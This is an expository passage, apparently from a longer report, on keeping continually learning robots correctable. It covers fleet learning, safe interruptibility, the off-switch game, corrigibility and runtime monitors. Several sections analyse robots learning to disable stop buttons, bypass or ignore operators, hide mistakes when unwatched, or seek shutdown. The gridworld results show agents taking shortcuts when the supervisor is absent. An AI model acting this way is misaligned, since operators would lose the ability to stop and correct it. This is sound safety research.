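A = points during the stretch + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to finish a task, and ten steps later it predicts only 70 more. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, because the robot has saved 20 steps compared with the first prediction. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the action is labeled "positive". When a person takes over from the robot, all of that person's actions also get this label. When the robot goes back to work, its input includes the label "positive", so it imitates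 the better actions in its record.

The company tested two rounds of this cycle on several tasks. Four robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts per round without human corrections, and the number of garments they folded per hour rose by 50%. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without human help and 360 in which people could step in. Output fell after the first round and doubled after the second, so the first update was a poor guide to how well the method worked.

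In another test, a robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is encouraging, because a control problem becomes serious when retraining fails to remove it. But the fault was easy to spot, and the robot always started with the same orange shirt in the same position. Mistakes that nobody has noticed or can reproduce are harder to correct by retraining.

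Each round of training starts again from the original pre-trained model and uses all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. It also gives people a natural point to test the new policy before releasing it.

### Practice across a fleet

Other teams have shortened this cycle until it has no separate release step. In *SOP*, ten two-armed robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes for three hours while a central computer trained on their experience. New parameters usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switched to them at a safe point, such as the end of an attempt. Final success rates on the three kinds of task were 94%, 96% and 98%. People still took over when a robot was about to fail, but nobody approved each new set of parameters.

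In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots practiced eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. Their single shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. Unlike methods that only imitate corrections, this one also uses unaided attempts, including failed ones, to estimate the value of actions.

The largest of these experiments, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used no human corrections during practice. People first demonstrated five tasks and corrected the robots' mistakes. Up to 96 robots then practised on their own, while operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt failed, the system took roughly its last three seconds and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. The policy then trained more often on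 what the successful robots had done in those moments. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

A single robot can change through practice only as fast as it collects data, and Tidd notes that "one minute of data takes one minute of real time." A fleet avoids this limit by working in parallel. The 96 robots logged 660 hours in less than eight hours, as much as one robot could gather in nearly four weeks of continuous work. Together they completed about 24 attempts a minute, so a small staff could record the outcomes but could not realistically review what the policy learned from each attempt.

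Practice can make a robot worse, even when it imitates only successful attempts. With 16 robots, one training method raised success at phone packing to 86.7%. Without the method's search for moments similar to the failures, success fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started. With only eight robots, even the full method lowered success at both phone packing and stool assembly. The builders detected these declines by testing each policy afterwards on separate robots. An operator whose robot practises at home has no such test unless somebody sets one up.

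The outcome labels also leave out a lot. A robot that scratches a phone while packing it may still be labelled a "success", and its movements then become training examples for the whole fleet. Goal misgeneralisation involves the same weakness.

These results come mainly from AgiBot and from tests on its robots, and independent teams have not yet confirmed them. They also concern supervised work stations. Still, they make it hard to argue that learning in deployment is a distant prospect.

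### What a robot can lose by learning

A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training on one task can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. In simplified form, a training step on a new task is

θ′ = θ − η g_new

where g_new is the direction in which the new task's error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The error on an old task then changes by about −η (g_old · g_new). If both tasks pull the parameters in similar directions, the product is positive and the old task improves too. If they pull in opposite directions, the old task gets worse, and nothing in the new data reveals it.

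The usual defence against forgetting old tasks is to keep practising them. The system in *SOP* gives each task an equal share of the training and takes at least a fifth of each task's examples from old demonstrations. A single policy trained this way did well at all three kinds of task. However, the robots were practising those tasks, so the success rates can't show whether the policy got worse at anything else. *SOP* lists continually learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

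For an operator, the worst thing for a robot to lose is a safety habit it seldom uses. For example, a kitchen robot may have learned in the factory to slow down when a child comes near. If no child visits for two months, the robot gets no practice that would preserve the habit. Its success rate at clearing tables may keep rising while the habit fades, and the loss becomes visible only when a child walks in.

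How quickly this would happen in a real robot is unknown. The nearest known case among language models is the emergent misalignment that can follow narrow further training. Qin and colleagues tested a related question, whether a taught rule works as its author intended. They taught three small language models to refuse certain actions, then tried them on new cases from a set of 14 scenarios. The models became more cautious in general but followed the specific rule hardly better than models given a scrambled version with no usable content. Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, behaved sensibly with or without the rule.

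These tests suggest that when a robot behaves well, its operator can't be sure that their rule is the reason. If the good behaviour comes from the underlying model, it may disappear when the supplier replaces that model. The tests don't measure how safe behaviour degrades over time, because none of the models had spent months rewriting itself.

### A fixed identity for a robot that keeps learning

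A version number identifies a policy that no longer changes, but it means little for a robot that has been rewriting its skills for a month. Qin and colleagues instead propose identifying a robot by what it is allowed to do. Before the robot starts work, its operator fixes a machine-readable contract that covers the robot's purpose, its forbidden actions, its powers, the bodies it may control and the people who may update it. A standard cryptographic function turns the contract into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anybody alters the contract. A separate program that doesn't learn checks every action the policy proposes. The contract divides changes into two kinds.

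- A change within the contract, such as a better way to grip a cup, goes ahead without permission and leaves an entry in a signed log.
- A change that would widen the contract, such as new powers, a different body or a different model supplier, needs the operator's cryptographic signature. It produces a new hash on a public record.

If a change turns out badly, the operator can return the robot to an earlier signed contract. After an accident, the log should show which contract was in force.

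The scheme depends on the checking program judging actions by their effects, not their names, because a forbidden action could otherwise get through under a harmless name. Qin and colleagues tried 32 such tricks on several checkers in a software test. A checker that looked only at names let 75% of them through. Two checkers that examined the text of the action more closely let through 50% and 25%, and one that traced what the action touched while it was running stopped them all. This is a good result for a small test, but the 32 tricks were known in advance, and a determined attacker would look for others.

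Software effects are also easier to trace than physical ones. A program can record that an action changed a file or spent money, but a robot's movement alone may not reveal its effect, as the kettle example showed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checkers exist only for restricted sets of actions, and that no general method can decide the effect of every possible program.

The contract also doesn't prevent a robot from pursuing the wrong goal within its powers. A tidying robot needs permission to throw things away, and that permission also lets it throw away a family photograph. The contract does limit how far a robot's powers can spread, which matters most when the robot acquires skills that nobody foresaw. It also gives the operator a veto when a supplier replaces a model but keeps its name. The operator can only use the veto if they learn of the replacement, and testing the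 model's behaviour may not reveal it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answers to all 24 items in a test that Qin and colleagues designed to tell models apart.

The proposal also makes the operator's attention a weak point. People who have to sign ten requests a day will soon sign without reading, and the system will enforce a contract with the wrong limits as strictly as a good one. Qin and colleagues, who built a system of this type, know of no robot that has spent its full working life under one.

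### How updates use up test evidence

Testing can't show that a robot will never fail, but a long record without failures shows that failures are probably rare. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining risk as the probability that a scenario that occurs in use is unsafe. Which scenarios occur depends on both the robot and its surroundings, so a test record is evidence about a particular policy in a particular kind of place, and a change to either weakens that evidence.

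The amount of testing needed follows from a short calculation. If a robot fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). This probability drops to 5% when

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If robots run for a total of n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that their failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, because robots with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. To show in this way that a dangerous failure happens at most once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without one. About 340 robots working day and night would log this in a year.

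If the company updates the policy every week, each version runs for only about 58,000 hours. A failure-free record of that length bounds the failure rate at one per 19,000 hours. The fleet's total hours and safety record are unchanged, but the evidence for the current version is 52 times weaker. To reach the original target for every weekly version, the company would need nearly 18,000 robots running nonstop. If new parameters arrive every few minutes, no version runs long enough to build up a meaningful record.

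The reliability targets are demanding even for robots that are not updated. He and colleagues cite thresholds for large-scale use of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. To support the second figure, a robot would have to handle about 30,000 items without a failure. The phone-packing robots failed to complete their task twice in 120 trials. These failures were not injuries, but they show that a robot can succeed in about 98% of trials and still fall far short of the threshold for large-scale use.

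The calculation for weekly updates is a worst case, because it treats each version as a completely new robot. Consecutive versions usually have a lot in common, and an engineer would be foolish to ignore a year of safe operation. The difficulty is to say how much of it still counts. Let δ be the probability that an hour's work would have gone differently with the new version. Then

λ_new ≤ λ_old + δ

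since the new robot can fail in an hour when the old one wouldn't have failed only if something went differently. If an update affects one hour in a thousand, this guarantees only that the new version has at most one extra failure per thousand hours. The old bound of one in a million survives only if the update changes almost nothing, in which case there was little reason to install it.

The true failure rate will usually be much lower than this bound, since most changes in behaviour are harmless. To claim a lower rate, the company needs an argument about what the update changed. It can feed recorded camera images to the old and new policies and examine the cases where their actions differ. This finds many problems with little effort, but once the new policy acts differently, the recordings no longer reliably show what the robot's camera would have seen. The comparison can therefore miss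 errors that compound over many steps.

Evidence gathered before an update remains most reliable for the parts that the update doesn't change. If a separate circuit limits the arm's speed, the circuit's 3 million hours of testing still count after 52 updates to the policy, provided that the new policies don't strain the circuit in ways the testing didn't cover. A company that wants to update its robots frequently therefore has a strong reason to rely as much as possible on parts that don't learn to keep the robots safe. It could also release each update to a small part of the fleet first. That limits how many people a bad version can harm, although rare failures take longer to appear in a small group.

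### What EU law requires of machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, is one of two European laws that deal directly with machines that change after sale. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour" and, as Perlo and colleagues explain, forbids a machine with such behaviour to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It also requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and that data on its safety-related decisions remain available for a year.

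Limits on tasks and movement suit a lift that learns or a fenced factory arm. They restrict a household robot less, because its defined task is housework and its movement space is the whole house. Perlo and colleagues also find the duty to keep the machine correctable unclear. It could mean changing the robot's actions as they happen or sending it a new model later, and only the first would help someone standing in front of the robot.

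The AI Act adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. If a high-risk system continues to learn after deployment, Article 15 requires its maker to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Fleets that train on their own successful attempts feed outputs back into training in this way, and the phone-packing policy that fell to 64.2% shows that this can make performance worse.

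Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the rules. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This spares makers a new assessment after each practice session, but it is hard to say what they can determine in advance. They can document the training procedure, but the same procedure improved phone packing with 96 robots and made it worse with eight. The article covers changes in performance as well as in the system itself, so a sensible reading is that makers should also commit to limits on the robot's performance and check that it stays within them.

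Perlo and colleagues see a contradiction between the Machinery Regulation, which requires records to be kept for a year, and the AI Act, which sets a minimum of six months, but a maker can satisfy both by keeping everything for a year. A robot updated weekly would run 52 policies in that year, and in *Learning from Fleet Experience* robots doing the same task could run different versions at the same time. Investigators who know when an accident happened would still need to know which version the robot was running and have a saved copy of it.

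## What a learning robot learns from being interrupted

A robot that keeps learning after delivery also learns from its operator's interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying matters more, so the robot's designers give it a bigger reward for carrying. But it rains half the time, and when the robot gets caught in the rain, a worker has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside.

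Suppose that a day of carrying earns 1.0 and a day of sorting earns 0.6, and that rain interrupts half of the outdoor days, which then earn nothing. On average, going out earns

½ × 1.0 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers ranked the two jobs correctly and the worker was right to rescue the robot, but together they have taught it to avoid the more important job. The robot doesn't need to know that the worker exists. It only compares what it earned on the days it went out with what it earned on the days it stayed in.

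A robot that sorts too many boxes is a small problem. But the same comparison would also favour jamming the door if this kept the worker inside and let the robot keep earning 1.0 in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong worry most that a robot could learn in this way to disable its own stop button.

They call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. However often people have stopped it, it should end up behaving as though nobody would ever do so again, so it has learned no reason either to avoid interruptions or to seek them. In simplified notation, the robot acts according to

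π_int(a | s) = θ I(s) π_stop(a | s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a | s)

Here I(s) is 1 if the operator has called for a stop in situation s and 0 otherwise, π_stop is a safe behaviour such as standing still, and θ is the probability that the robot's software acts on the call. The agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 while the underlying policy π still approaches the one that would earn the most reward without interruptions. A stop works whatever action π would have chosen, because π_stop replaces π.

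### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

The Future of Humanity Institute warned that the obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted days from the training data, changes an agent's behaviour in unfortunate ways. For example, if an operator stops a robot whenever it slides towards the edge of a loading dock, deleting those days leaves only the days when it didn't slide, so the route along the edge looks safe to the robot.

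Orseau and Armstrong instead change how the robot records an interruption. If the robot logs that it tried to carry boxes and ended up indoors with nothing, it learns to value carrying less. In their scheme, the stop command changes the robot's action, so the robot logs that it went outside and then took the action "return". Carrying keeps its value of 1.0 because the robot logs that action only when it actually takes it.

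Whether going out also keeps its value depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action they move the relevant entry towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (value of the next situation)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, r is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The methods differ only in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for any action there, even if the robot takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next.

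Going outside earns nothing by itself, so with γ set to 1 the target for going outside is the value of being outside. The table gives 1.0 for carrying a box there and 0 for returning. On a rainy day the stop command makes the robot return. Q-learning still sets the target to 1.0, because carrying was the best action available, while Sarsa sets it to 0, the value of returning. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When someone interrupts the robot, their Safe-Sarsa draws an action from the robot's own policy and uses the value of that action instead. Once the robot has learned to carry boxes when it is outside, this value is nearly always 1.0.

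| Learning rule | Credit for going out on a dry day | Credit on a rainy day | Average | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Go out |
| Sarsa | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | Stay in and earn 0.6 |
| Safe-Sarsa | 1.0 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 | Go out |

Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, summarises the idea as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

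Sarsa correctly predicts that going out will earn 0.5 on average if the worker keeps coming out in the rain. The safely interruptible robot has the wrong forecast, and it will keep walking into the rain while the worker keeps carrying it back. Its designers accept this inefficiency so that the robot never learns to treat the worker as an obstacle.

### Where real robots break the assumptions

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other. It also assumes that the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A kitchen robot's cameras produce a practically unlimited number of different images, and the robot can't make a broken glass whole again. Its operators wouldn't let it try every action near a hot stove even once. Robots also use neural networks instead of a table to store their estimates, so changing one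 estimate can alter many others.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bias disappears only in the limit, so the proof doesn't establish how a robot will behave in its first year.

A robot that always obeys a stop at a certain doorway never explores what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ, the probability that the robot obeys a stop, below 1 during learning. In one version of their proof, θ can follow 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. The robot would still ignore 10% of stops after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. This may be tolerable in a simulation, but hardly in a machine that can injure people. If a maker sets θ to 1 from the start, the button is reliable but the guarantee about learning no longer holds.

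What a robot learns from an interruption also depends on how it is stopped. When an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, the policy keeps sending commands but the arm doesn't move. No other action is substituted for the one the policy chose, so the interruption looks like an event in the world, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it as it would a slippery floor. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) starts from the same problem, that a robot collects less reward when somebody ends a trial early. It suggests a different approach, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes as continuing the episode in simulation after an interruption. For this to work, the simulation has to be good enough that the robot doesn't learn errors from it.

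Many robots learn by other methods, such as policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. Leike and colleagues note that these are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting agents can change the joint policy that a server learns for a whole fleet, so stopping a robot in one kitchen may affect robots in others.

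Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of their result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. No computer could run such an agent, but the proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility. The result covers only what an agent learns from its own interruptions, so it doesn't cover a robot like Palisade's dog, whose language model had presumably learned from its training text what a shutdown button does.

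It also does not cover stops that the robot can predict. If a robot shuts down for maintenance at two o'clock every night, its operator wants it to put the tray down five minutes before. A robot that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to do so, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### Takeovers as a training signal

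Safe interruptibility prevents a robot from learning anything from a stop. People who train robots usually want the robot to learn from interruptions, because a person who takes over generally has a good reason, and the robot could learn that reason.

In *RLIF* (2023), Luo, Dong and colleagues treated the takeover as a penalty. The robot gets −1 for the action just before a person steps in and 0 for everything else, including completing the task. The method is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows the car a poor way to drive, but the braking is good evidence that something had already gone wrong. By learning to avoid the situations that lead to takeovers, the robot can become better at the task than the person supervising it.

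A real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres while a person watched and corrected it through a 3D mouse. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded every time. On another task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

The results depend on when people step in. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with artificial supervisors. One of them, supervising a two-legged walker, could walk only about 20% as well as a reference expert. When this supervisor intervened mostly after bad actions, the walker ended up slightly better than the expert. When it intervened at random, the walker reached about 19% of the expert's score. An operator who takes over for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions, such as a phone call or the end of a shift, adds this kind of noise.

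The warehouse robot would do badly under this rule. It would lose half a point a day on average by going out and nothing by sorting boxes, so it would stay inside even if carrying were worth a hundred times as much.

Amin and colleagues instead train π*0.6 to imitate whatever the person does during a takeover, and the reward has no term for the takeover itself. If a worker steers the warehouse robot indoors when it starts to rain, and the robot's cameras can see the rain, the robot learns to go indoors in the rain, as the worker wanted.

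This approach assumes that people's corrections are good, which Amin and colleagues accept isn't always true. They call taking over from the robot a disruptive event, and observe that even experts can't keep their corrections consistent in quality or use them to improve subtle things such as speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for the rest.

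Takeovers can still affect the robot's scores indirectly. The value function, the network that predicts how many steps remain, learns from complete attempts, including those that a person helped to finish. Like Sarsa, it estimates what really happens, interruptions and all. Suppose a robot folding a shirt expects to need 100 more steps. It hesitates over the collar for ten steps, and in the past a skilled person has always stepped in at this point and finished within 40. The hesitation then has an advantage of

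−10 − 40 + 100 = 50

and could get a positive label, so the robot would learn to hesitate. If people usually need 150 steps after taking over, the advantage is −60 and the robot learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. These numbers are hypothetical, and the effect is an inference from the training rule rather than something that Amin and colleagues report. It shows that leaving the takeover out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the robot learns nothing about takeovers.

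### Working better or avoiding the operator

A robot that loses a point for each takeover can improve its score in two ways. Let m be the chance that it makes a mistake during an attempt, and d the chance that the operator notices the mistake and steps in. If people take over only after mistakes, the expected penalty is

m × d

Suppose a robot loses one point each time its operator interrupts a mistake. If it makes mistakes in 20% of attempts and the operator catches 90% of them, it loses an average of 0.18 points per attempt. The robot could reduce this to 0.09 by making half as many mistakes, or by working with its back to the operator, if the operator then caught only 45% of its mistakes. The penalty and the takeover rate would fall by the same amount in both cases, so neither shows whether the robot is making fewer mistakes or the operator is missing more of them.

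Luo and colleagues' results do show that their arm learned the task, because they measured success separately. The arm also had little opportunity to learn anything else, since it worked at a fixed bench in front of a person and could change m much more than d. A household robot can close a door behind it, or leave the difficult dishes until its owner has gone to bed. To learn this, it would need only a record in which mistakes made late at night were penalized less.

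Imitating corrections doesn't directly create this incentive, because the robot gains nothing simply by preventing a takeover. Imitation is the safer of the two methods for an operator worried about resistance, but the people who step in need more skill.

Neither set of robot experiments tested for avoidance. Luo and colleagues measured success and how often people intervened, while Amin and colleagues mainly measured success and the number of tasks completed per hour. A robot could do well on all of these measures while making more mistakes when nobody was watching.

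Leike and colleagues did build direct tests, though only in small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one, an agent has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where it has a 50% chance of an interruption that holds it in place until the episode ends. Stepping on a button first disables the interruptions, at the price of a slightly longer walk. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1, up to a limit of 100 steps. Ignoring the few steps of walking, the direct route is worth about

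½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25

and the detour over the button is worth nearly 50. The desired agent ignores the button anyway, and a hidden safety score, which the agent never sees, measures whether it does.

In another of these worlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is away. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is there. Its designers want it to take the long way round every time, but it earns more reward by taking the shortcut when the supervisor is away.

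Leike and colleagues trained two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the full set of worlds. In the tests where the reward and the safety score differ, including both of these, the agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on safety. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the problem. The result shows that ordinary reward learning can teach an agent to avoid interruption when a button is within reach and pressing it earns more reward. It doesn't show how often a real robot would discover such a button in a house where almost everything else it could try is useless.

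Researchers could run a similar test on a physical robot. During practice, they would block the operator's view in a random half of the attempts, in a way the robot could detect, while a separate camera recorded every attempt. If the robot made more mistakes when the operator couldn't see, or began to block the view itself, it would have learned to avoid the operator as well as to do its job.

### The off-switch game

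A robot could also treat a stop as information about what people want. This is the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to let a person decide. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the switch.

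The robot's view of the switch makes all the difference. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the robot treats the switch as a random event, like lightning, that happens 20% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so it should prevent the interruption. The warehouse robot's record makes the rain look random in this way. But if the person presses the switch exactly when the action would do harm, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot then loses nothing by being stopped, because the person stops it only when stopping is better.

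People make mistakes, however. Let p be the probability that the person decides wrongly, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 20 × p = 9 − 11p

This is more than 7 only if p is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that estimates its operator is wrong more often than this will calculate that it does better by bypassing the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

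Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions are informative. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person pressed the switch at random.

They think it is sometimes acceptable for a robot to bypass a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot's operator needs to be sure that the robot won't treat them like the toddler.

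### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The robot decides using its own estimate of p, which can be too low. In the case of the napkin with a wedding ring wrapped inside it, the operator knows about the ring and presses stop, but the robot's camera shows only a dirty napkin on its way to the waste. After a few such incidents, the robot may put p at 0.25. Waiting then seems worth only 6.25, so the robot acts at once, even though the operator has never been wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies versions of the game where the players see only part of the situation, as people and robots nearly always do.

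Learning also reduces the uncertainty that makes the robot defer. Suppose that after a year of practice it believes the action is good with probability 0.99. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, so waiting is better only if p is below about 0.02. The new robot would defer to an operator who is wrong one time in 20, but the experienced robot would not. Writers on AI alignment call this the problem of fully updated deference.

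A robot that is right 99% of the time may not have earned more independence, because its confidence may come from a biased record. If so, the off switch is most useful when the robot sees least reason to respect it. Even a robot that knew exactly what a person values would still need the switch because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know some fact that makes the planned action disastrous.

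*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a more basic objection to building robots that are unsure of their goals. Such uncertainty helps only if it includes the possibility that is actually true. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it was never uncertain about the mistake the programmers had made.

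Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the effects of a wrong model as a question for future work. They also acknowledge that their game has only one round and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action's value in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

Their advice to designers is to make the robot's uncertainty accurate rather than as large as possible, because a robot that is too sure of itself is hard to correct and one that is too unsure isn't much use. In their simulations, extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose robots. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original work's typically unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs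 and the person's errors. It showed that five statistics determine what the robot will do, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of errors. This makes the game more general, but an engineer would still have to build a robot that reasons this way, and the robots trained on takeovers do not.

### Why an indifferent robot may not protect its switch

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible system doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage. It stays correctable as it changes, and any new agents it builds must be correctable too. For a robot that writes its own skills, this would mean that every new skill stops on command.

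Researchers have examined a simple partial solution, which is to give the robot one payoff for doing its job and another for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The second payoff is hard to choose. Suppose that finishing the job has a payoff of 10, that there is an even chance somebody will press the button, and that the robot can block or provoke a press by giving up 1 from its payoff.

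- If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and blocking it is worth 9, so the robot blocks it.
- If shutting down is worth 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 and provoking a press is worth 15, so the robot provokes one.
- If shutting down is worth 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and interfering in either direction is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

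A robot that seeks shutdown may be as dangerous as one that avoids it. If it can't reach its off button, it might do something harmful so that somebody switches it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this problem is not so serious, and that designers could give an AI shutdown as its goal. An AI that escaped human control would then switch itself off. This design is more attractive for a program in a sealed test than for a kitchen robot, which could cause damage, such as by dropping plates, to get itself switched off.

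If the robot gets the same payoff whether or not someone presses the button, it is indifferent to the button. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI with ordinary goals would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would not.

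But a robot that has no reason to break its switch may also have no reason to protect it. Suppose the cable to the stop button lies across the robot's path, and walking around it takes 0.1 points off the robot's score. With both payoffs at 10, the robot gets 10 if it walks straight over the cable and tears it out, and 9.9 if it walks around. So it tears out the cable, even though it gains nothing from the switch being broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement, which indifference alone doesn't meet.

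A penalty for damaging the cable would protect only the cable. Soares and colleagues distrust such additions in general, because a capable system that still has a reason to resist will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. A penalty is more promising for an indifferent robot, which isn't looking for a way to resist, but someone still has to think of every part the switch depends on, including the battery in the remote control and the space in front of the button. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

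Safe interruptibility has the same gap. A warehouse robot trained with Q-learning does not learn to avoid the worker or the stop button. But it also learns to act as though nobody will press the button again, so it will stack boxes in front of the button if that is a convenient place for them.

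## How an operator can notice trouble in time

An operator will probably notice boxes stacked in front of a stop button, but most signs of trouble are less obvious. The operator can watch the outcomes of the robot's work, its movements, the plan it states in words, and the signals inside its network. Some of these give earlier warning than others, and each reveals some of the three grades of losing control better than others.

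| What the operator watches | Faults | Wrong-goal behaviour | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Visible, but often after the damage | Visible to somebody who knows what the household wants | Visible only if somebody tries to stop the robot |
| Movements | Often visible early, as hesitation or jerking | Usually invisible, because the robot moves normally | Visible if the robot blocks a person, though this may be an accident |
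| Stated plan | Often invisible, because a robot can carry out a good plan badly | Visible if the plan mentions the unwanted step | Visible if the planner writes about avoiding the stop |
| Internal signals | Sometimes detectable before the damage | Detectable only if somebody knows what to look for | Detectable only if somebody knows what to look for |

A learned policy plans movements in short, overlapping runs, so a program can catch trouble early by checking whether successive plans agree. *ActProbe* (2026) combines this check with the size of the planned movements, and reports alarms before a failure is visible. The method needs no access to the network's internals, which helps an operator who rents a policy from another company. However, a stalled robot can pass a consistency check because it keeps planning to stand still. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot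 Policies* (2026) therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing.

A robot's stated plan is the easiest thing for an operator to read, but it may leave out the important part. An operator who reads "throw away the rubbish" still doesn't know what the robot treats as rubbish, which could include things worth keeping.

Internal signals can separate causes that look the same from outside. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the policy may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly, or it may have triggered the closing too early. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe MIND, a method that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. They give a feature a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if that description is true nearly every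 time the feature is strongly active, and they check the name on new runs. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy triggered the closing too early.

Ahmed and colleagues also forced individual features to high values. In one policy, this moved the arm in the direction given by the feature's name for 12 of 14 motion features. In another, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction, so a feature's name can be accurate without showing how the network uses the feature.

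### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a robot as it works and raises an alarm or triggers a stop. Most monitors for learned policies compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

The score can estimate how likely the robot is to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network g on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. At each step, g reads the policy's internal state e, a function σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up the results:

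s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

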